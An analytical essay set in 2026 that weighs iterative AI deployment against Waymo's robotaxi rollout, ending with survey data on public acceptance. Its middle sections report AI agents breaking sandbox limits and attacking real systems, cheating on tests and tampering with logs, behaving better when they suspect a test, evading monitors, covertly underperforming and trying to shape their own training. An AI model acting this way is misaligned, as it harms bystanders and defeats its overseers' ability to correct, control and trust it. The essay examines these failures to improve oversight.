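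OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block releases over bad behaviour even when it can't measure the behaviour precisely. It also said it had not fully recognised how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It learned this from deployment, and testers are unlikely to discover by themselves what hundreds of millions of people will want. But this failure was easy to notice because the flattery was blatant. A model that was only a little too agreeable might have stayed in use for months.

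### The long-running model

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods and let a limited number of staff use it under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes what went wrong. Earlier models usually gave up when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

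In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to report its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions and posted on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, despite restrictions meant to keep it off the internet. In another case it got past a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and it told the user plainly that it was doing so.

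OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from these incidents. It found that the model was bad at remembering instructions over long sessions and trained it to do better. It also added a monitor that reviews a whole session, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model tried to stop every program it had permission to stop on a machine, and failed only because the command timed out. OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention. It gave no rates from before and after the changes, so outsiders can't tell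 how much the model improved.

OpenAI presents this as an example of iterative deployment, and it is a good one. Few people had access, someone was watching, and the company checked its fix before resuming. But it all happened inside the company, so it is evidence for gradual, monitored use and not for releasing models to the public.

OpenAI quickly closed the unauthorised GitHub post, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The post contained a useful training technique, so no harm came of it. If it had contained someone's medical records, closing it quickly would not have restored that person's privacy.

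In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that people learned of such escapes largely because the models were trying to report that they had finished a task. If models also escape for other reasons, people may never find out.

### Agents that left their test environments

The day after publishing that account, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had carried out the attack on Hugging Face during a test. The company had developed new safeguards for long-running models in another setting but had not used them in that test.

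According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for each other on 12 May, and one reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed both late that month. But when the agents caused an outage in early July, the leaders who dealt with it didn't know how significant the messages were. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed testing, and by 8 July the agents were online again. From 11 July, they broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI began investigating on 19 July, after a security alert, and made the connection to Hugging Face the next day.

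The July repair failed for much the same reason as Waymo's update for school buses did. The company fixed one fault without understanding everything that was going wrong.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company started on 23 July and within a day had found three incidents, involving six of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, Claude did have access. It then broke into the systems of three real organisations.

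Three different models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and continued its attack. It got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then talked itself out of the idea. It published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.
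- An unnamed research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

This might mean that newer models behave better, but Anthropic itself warns against concluding much from three incidents.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident in July while testing Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. The model went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge to accept it. AISI (2026) says this caused no real-world harm, although Anthropic counts real people and organisations among those affected.

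AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI could resume most of its work by 1 October. These organisations learned from failure, and OpenAI's openness helped Anthropic find failures of its own.

All these incidents happened in tests with some of the usual safeguards switched off, so they don't show how often released products do the same. When OpenAI later repeated the hacking test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and setup, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did.

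### Whether developers can see the failures

Developers noticed GPT-4o's flattery far sooner than they noticed what their agents were doing.

| Failure | Began | Developer understood it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | 24 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | 3 days |
| OpenAI agents reaching the internet | 26 May 2026 | 19–20 July 2026 | About 8 weeks |
| First three Claude incidents | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | About 3 months |
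| Fourth Claude incident | January 2026 | August 2026 | About 7 months |

Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Victims did not reliably notice the intrusions either. Hugging Face detected its intruders, but the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed nothing.

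Current models therefore only partly meet the condition that their failures be visible. The agents' actions were all recorded, but nobody read the records in time. OpenAI already had AI monitors reading the reasoning of many of its models, but it had not used them on these tests. It found afterwards that its latest monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. A company can solve this problem by running monitors everywhere, and OpenAI now requires them whenever its more capable models use tools in training or testing.

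Future models may be harder to monitor. In the AISI report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

One of those properties is that a model has to write down its reasoning to solve hard problems. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the report, says that GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

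AISI also told models to try to escape simulated test environments, with a monitor that could see their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.45 × 0.36). AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions.

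Nobody knows how common AI failures are in ordinary use. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, argue that a count of AI incidents can't measure risk unless people also know how much the systems are used and what share of incidents get reported. They cite driverless cars as a technology with better data, because California requires companies testing them to report collisions and publishes the miles driven.

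Even Anthropic's figures are hard to turn into a rate. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while nine in 43 is more than one in five. Many of the 141,006 runs may have had no working internet connection, in which case Claude had no chance to misbehave in this way. To publish something like Waymo's crash rate, a developer would have to count the runs in which the model could have misbehaved as well as those in which it did.

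### Whether people can recover

No failure of an AI model has yet prevented developers from trying again, so failures have been recoverable in the most basic sense. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day, paused its long-running model, and restricted access to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. It could do this because the models ran on computers it controlled.

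AI models' failures are only partly recoverable if recovery means undoing the harm. Someone who quit a job that weekend because ChatGPT encouraged them did not get it back when OpenAI restored the old version. During the Hugging Face attack, agents copied some private data into a public dataset, where others could have read it before anyone took it down. The damage one agent does can also help another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in a separate test, a model from Astra's family found a security key that earlier agents had left exposed and used it to give itself administrator access.

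On 19 July the agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. This is the most worrying detail for recovery, because a developer needs control of its computers to shut a model down. The agents were looking for test answers, and OpenAI stopped them. It is unknown whether OpenAI could have stopped them if they had been trying to stay in control. In Anthropic's first three incidents, Claude did not try to copy itself elsewhere.

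OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators agrees in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, but adds that it might be the last warning people get, because more capable agents might do something similar without being noticed, or do more damage before anyone could respond.

### Whether models know they are being tested

A model that behaves well only until it can get away with misbehaving must be able to tell a test from ordinary use, and the newest models often suspect that they are being tested.

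AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't mean that it behaved differently in those cases. How well the tests predict ordinary behaviour also depends on how often the model has the same suspicion in ordinary use. A model might misbehave only when it doesn't suspect a test. If it suspected one in 96% of tests and 10% of ordinary sessions, it would misbehave in 4% of tests and 90% of ordinary sessions. If it suspected a test 96% of the time in both, the tests would be a fair guide because it would misbehave equally often in each.

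There is some evidence that suspecting a test affects what models do. In an audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal activity and found that awareness of being tested was connected to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic allows Claude to suspect a test but asks it to behave the same way regardless.

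*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), by another LessWrong author, measures the effect more directly. peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat, and it took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated about as often either way (57% and 53%). This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But a developer who tested only with the benchmark line would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating on that task almost fivefold.

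### Misbehaviour in pursuit of a task

Most of the serious misbehaviour in 2026 came from models trying too hard to do what someone had asked. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to find answers to a hacking test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the attack. OpenAI is now training its models to stop and say so when a task looks impossible.

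This kind of failure can still involve deception. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test. About 1,200 of them then used the shared messages, and some spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheats, including by attempting to tamper with logs. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that roughly 700 agents took part in the attacks on Hugging Face. Many were trying to fool a check that they had read about online but that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

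Some agents read the messages, called the plan unethical and refused to join in. Others had doubts but carried on when another agent told them to.

Models can also mislead people about their reasons. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often decided, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

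Fable 5.2's cheating was easy to overlook for a different reason. The model misdescribed the numbers in its own code, and its explanations were so convincing that when peralice first read the runs an automated grader had marked as cheating, the grader seemed to be at fault.

Current AI models do not meet the condition that failures be non-strategic, at least over the length of a task. They sometimes hide what they have done because they expect a person or a scoring system to reject it.

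### Sustained concealment

Nobody has publicly documented a model hiding an aim of its own for months, across many tasks, until it had a chance to act on it. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing its own goal in its first three incidents, and OpenAI's agents wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing and whether it was allowed.

Researchers have observed some parts of the behaviour separately. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests, built with the research group Apollo Research, for "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic took such actions, although in situations constructed to bring them out.

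*Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) collects later examples of what it calls "sparks of scheming". OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra covertly underperformed on safety research tasks, and Fable 5.2 reportedly tried to influence its own training to preserve its values. N8 Programs doesn't think these examples are coherent or insidious enough to count as full scheming, and argues that the models' motives often look benevolent. Good motives would be only partly reassuring, because a developer who wants to correct a model's values needs the model not to resist, even when it believes its values are good.

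No one knows whether any current model is concealing an aim over a long period. No case has been documented, which is some evidence against it, particularly because the models that misbehaved in 2026 often did little to hide it. But much of that evidence comes from reading models' written reasoning, and AISI's results suggest that this reasoning will reveal less as models learn to do more of their thinking without writing it down.

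## What public reaction shows about adaptation to AI

Even if developers learn little about a model's hidden behavior, gradual release might still give society time to adapt. Altman emphasizes this argument for iterative deployment more than any other. Robotaxis are a partial test of it, because Americans have had six years to get used to them since Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix.

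Adapting to a technology can mean accepting it, which people do when they stop minding it and start using it. In a stricter sense, it means building the rules, skills and institutions to manage it. Most surveys measure acceptance, whereas OpenAI's 2023 argument was mostly about adaptation in the stricter sense, since it mentioned adjusting the economy and putting regulation in place.

### Surveys since 2017

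In early 2017, 78% of Americans were afraid to ride in a self-driving car, according to a survey by the motoring organisation AAA (Fortune, 2017). The share had fallen to 63% by the end of that year. It rose to 73% the next spring, after several widely reported crashes, including the one that killed Elaine Herzberg (Hawkins, *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*). A later AAA survey put it at 68%, up from 55% a year before (CarList, *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise*).

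AAA also asks people whether they would trust a self-driving car. Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* reports that 15% said yes in 2022, 9% in 2024 and 13% in 2025. The 2025 survey had 888 respondents and a margin of error of 4.4 points, so the latest rise may be due to chance.

The most useful series is the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), which covers about 2,000 drivers a year. The foundation asked them how comfortable they would be using vehicles that could drive themselves anywhere at any time. Comfort with driverless trains rose over the period, while comfort with robotaxis, driverless buses and driverless private cars fell. Drivers also came to trust Level 2 driver assistance more, so they hadn't turned against automation in general.

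The survey happened to reach 316 of the same drivers at the start of the period and roughly five years later. The number who preferred a driverless car (Level 4 or 5) fell from about 107 to about 80, because 54 switched to a lower level and 27 switched from a lower level to Level 4 or 5. These drivers aren't a representative sample, but their answers suggest that some people who had liked the idea of driverless cars changed their minds.

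This series ends in the summer of 2025, before most of Waymo's expansion. *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) suggests that Americans have warmed to robotaxis since.

### People who have ridden in one

Few Americans have ridden in a driverless car. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 5% said they had, and 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in one (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). A survey of 8,567 adults in February and March put the share who had ridden in one at 7% (Batur and Pendyala, *America meets the self-driving car*). *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* (Kothari) summarises a market research group's January survey of more than 3,000 people, which compared places with and without Waymo.

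| Source | Question | With experience or local service | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop | Extremely or very comfortable riding | 40% of riders | 5% of non-riders |
| Batur and Pendyala | Comfortable riding alone | 72% of riders | 21% of non-riders |
| Kothari | Robotaxis should be legal | 52% in Waymo's areas | 34% elsewhere |
| Kothari | Would let their children ride | 30% of parents in Waymo's areas | 12% elsewhere |

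These gaps are large, but they don't show that riding changed anyone's mind, because people who already like driverless cars are more likely to book a ride. Even if no ride had ever changed an opinion, Batur and Pendyala's figures would result if about 20% of the people who are comfortable with driverless cars had tried one, compared with 2.6% of everyone else. That eightfold difference is plausible, since people with graduate degrees in the same survey were nearly six times as likely to have ridden as people with some college education.

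Some riders probably changed their minds, since an uneventful trip is reassuring. To find out how many, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after their first ride, or give free rides to people chosen at random.

Comparing cities avoids part of this problem, because hardly anyone moves to be near a Waymo. But Waymo chose its cities, and may have favored places where people were already keen on new technology. Local service also does not necessarily win people over. In early 2026, more than a year after Waymo had opened to everyone in Los Angeles, University of Southern California researchers surveyed 1,280 Los Angeles County residents. Only 9% considered driverless cars safe from crashes, the lowest figure for any kind of transport in the survey, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). However, the county is much bigger than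 Waymo's service area, and only 5% had used a driverless taxi in the past year.

Too few people have ridden in the cars for riding to have changed national opinion much, even if it is very persuasive. Even if rides caused the whole 51-point gap that Batur and Pendyala found, they would have raised the national figure by less than four points. So the falling comfort in the AAA Foundation's series doesn't refute the idea that people get used to the cars, though it does show that six years of gradual rollout can pass without most of the country becoming comfortable with them.

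### Attacks, unions and cities

Some people have attacked Waymo's cars. In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed one's windows and set it on fire, and people burned several more in Los Angeles in June 2025 during protests over immigration raids. InsideEVs reported in December 2026 that a man in Denver had been throwing eggs at Waymo's cars for months. It is hard to infer much about public opinion from these attacks, since the Los Angeles protesters were angry about something else and the Denver incidents involved only one man.

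The unions' resistance is better organised. Local branches of the Teamsters, a union that represents many professional drivers, have backed rules requiring a human driver in Massachusetts, Illinois and Washington, D.C., according to the lobby group NetChoice. The union has an obvious interest in drivers' jobs, but many other people share its concern, which a better crash record won't address. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a survey of 1,112 adults in May, 59% named job losses as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, the same share as named technical malfunctions.

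In the same survey, 31% supported allowing driverless taxis in their own town and 51% opposed it. Cities have limited power to act on such views. In September 2026 Newsweek described San Diego as cracking down on Waymo and asked whether other cities would follow, but Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Diego the next month. The state restricted the company far more with its freeway ban in November.

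Individual incidents can change opinion quickly, as the ten-point jump in fear in 2018 suggests. In October 2025 a Waymo ran over KitKat, a well-loved cat in San Francisco, and in January 2026 another struck a child who had come out from behind a parked car near a school in Santa Monica. No survey measured opinion just before and after these incidents, so their effect is unknown. The AAA Foundation's researchers suspect that coverage of robotaxis passing school buses and driving through police scenes has added to people's doubts.

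Paoletto reports that Elon Musk responded to the cat's death by agreeing that "many pets will be saved by autonomy." He may be right, but that prediction does not address the neighbourhood's grief for this particular cat.

### Whether people hold machines to a double standard

In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026), Jonathan Slotkin, the doctor who compared Waymo's record to a medical trial, argues that reactions like these slow the spread of cars that would save lives. He starts with the San Francisco power cut. Videos of stalled Waymos spread widely, and a city supervisor called for a hearing, although the cars had injured nobody. On an average day, about 115 Americans die in crashes involving human drivers, and those deaths made no news. Slotkin concludes that people demand flawless machines but accept deaths from human driving as a normal part of travel.

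The contrast is unfair in one respect, because it compares a whole country's driving with a single company's. At the national death rate that RAND used, human drivers covering the distance Waymo now drives would kill someone about every five or six months, so a single day without a death caused by Waymo is no evidence that its cars are safer. The injury figures Slotkin goes on to cite are much better evidence.

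He blames the double standard partly on vanity. Nearly all drivers think they are better than average, so they compare the machine with an idealised version of themselves. YouGov's survey supports this only slightly, since 72% said a car they drove themselves would be safer than a driverless one, and 65% said the same about a car driven by an average person. Most people evidently believe that driverless cars are more dangerous than ordinary drivers. That belief is probably wrong about Waymo's cars, but people who hold it aren't applying a double standard.

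A clearer test is to ask what people would choose if robotaxis were known to be safe. In a survey reported by hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*, 32% said they would choose a human driver even if robotaxis were cheaper and guaranteed to be safe. Some may not have believed the guarantee. Others may have wanted the driver to keep a job, or wanted help with their bags.

People can reasonably care about consent and control as well as average risk. Batur and Pendyala found that three in four Americans want communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport, and as many want to be able to take manual control if something goes wrong. People who had ridden in a driverless car trusted the cars far more than others did but were just as likely to want both, so fear of the technology can't fully explain these wishes.

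Average risk also doesn't show who gets hurt. Suppose robotaxis prevented 100 injuries to pedestrians in a city and caused ten that a human driver would have avoided. The city would be much safer, but the ten might be people who would otherwise have been unhurt, and they could fairly ask who had agreed to the trade-off. Slotkin could answer that nobody asks pedestrians to consent to drunk drivers either, and that a city that keeps robotaxis out is choosing the 100 injuries. That is a strong argument against banning the cars, but a weak reply to people who want a say in how companies introduce them. Texans, for instance, support self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies, according to Ardary (2026), in *Poll*.

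### Attitudes to AI in general

Americans are uneasy about AI too, although far more of them have used it. In a September survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, roughly the same share as want manual control of a driverless car. When asked which political party would handle AI better, 39% trusted neither.

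AI use is growing quickly, but public opinion of AI has not improved. The share of people who never use AI in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). The Pew Research Center (2026) found that 50% of people were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2025, and 52% were a year later. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that views worsened as use increased. Similarly, YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that people's impression of Waymo worsened in 2026 while more of them considered using it.

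Heavy users of AI like it more than people who never use it, just as robotaxi riders like robotaxis more than non-riders do. In a survey of 1,330 people in early 2026 by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 23% of heavy users were positive about AI and 34% were negative, compared with 11% positive and 46% negative among people who never use it. This gap is much smaller than the one between robotaxi riders and non-riders, and even heavy users were more negative than positive. Younger adults are the most enthusiastic about driverless cars, but 53% of people under 30 in the survey were negative about AI, compared with 32% of those over 64. Since younger people have led the way in adopting AI, this suggests that familiarity alone doesn't make people comfortable with it.

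### Getting used to AI and being ready for it

Society can adapt to a technology that most people dislike. While comfort with robotaxis was falling, NHTSA began to require crash reports. NetChoice reports that Austin's school district and Waymo worked together to collect data on school bus lights. People also learned more about the technology. In a J.D. Power survey cited in Pavlov's *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in*, 58% of Americans could correctly define full automation in 2026, up from 43% two years earlier, but their confidence in it hadn't changed. Distrust may even have helped society adapt, since the 71% who told YouGov they wanted more regulation of driverless cars give politicians a reason to pass it.

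People can also accept a technology before they have adapted to it. Drivers' growing trust in Level 2 systems may be a bad sign, since NHTSA found many Tesla drivers who had evidently stopped supervising theirs. Trust in chatbots could likewise be a bad sign where people have stopped checking the answers, but it would look like progress in a survey that counted only how many people use AI.

Companies have an obvious reason to seek public acceptance. *Waymo's Latest Play To Win Over Humans To Driverless Taxis* (Chemello, 2026) described, with some distaste, how Waymo was advertising its taxis on women's safety in November 2026. The claim has some basis in how women feel. In the Los Angeles survey, 21% of women considered driverless taxis safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13% for taxis with drivers. But advertising can increase ridership without helping a city prepare for the next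 power cut.

Robotaxis have a big advantage over AI models in public adaptation because they arrive one city at a time. People in Toronto can see what happens in San Francisco before they decide. *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (Wilson, 2026) reports that residents are willing to let Waymo test there, but only with a person behind the wheel. A new AI model usually reaches schools, hospitals and offices in many countries within days, so few of them can learn from places that had it first.

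Gradual release therefore gives institutions time to adapt, but doesn't ensure that they do. California's reporting law for frontier AI took effect about three years after ChatGPT's launch, and it didn't require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. Asking whether a hospital knows who checks an AI-written summary, or whether a regulator hears about a serious failure, would be a better way to judge whether society is adapting to AI than asking how many people feel comfortable with it.

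### People who never chose to take part

Unlike passengers, pedestrians don't choose to encounter a Waymo. In YouGov's survey, 62% said they would feel unsafe as a pedestrian in a city with driverless cars, compared with 26% in a city without them. Yet pedestrians seem to be among the main beneficiaries of Waymo's lower crash rate. Feeling unsafe is still a burden for someone who has to cross the road every day, but better information might reduce it.

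AI also affects bystanders. Hugging Face took no part in the test that led OpenAI's agents to attack it. A patient who has never used a chatbot may have a doctor who relies on one. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

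In some ways these people are worse off than a pedestrian. Someone hit by a Waymo knows what hit them and whom to blame, and the crash goes into a federal database, but a patient may never learn that an AI model made the mistake in their notes. Pedestrians also get most of the benefit when the cars improve, whereas Theusch fears that self-driving trucks will get better.

Developers are also less likely to learn from bystanders. ChatGPT's users can give an answer a thumbs-down, but a patient whose medical records were written with AI has no such button, so a developer that relies on user feedback could release several models without hearing from the people they harmed. Developers could let anyone report harm, with or without an account, and hospitals could tell patients when they use AI to help write records. These measures would give affected people a way to object, though neither would amount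 to consent.
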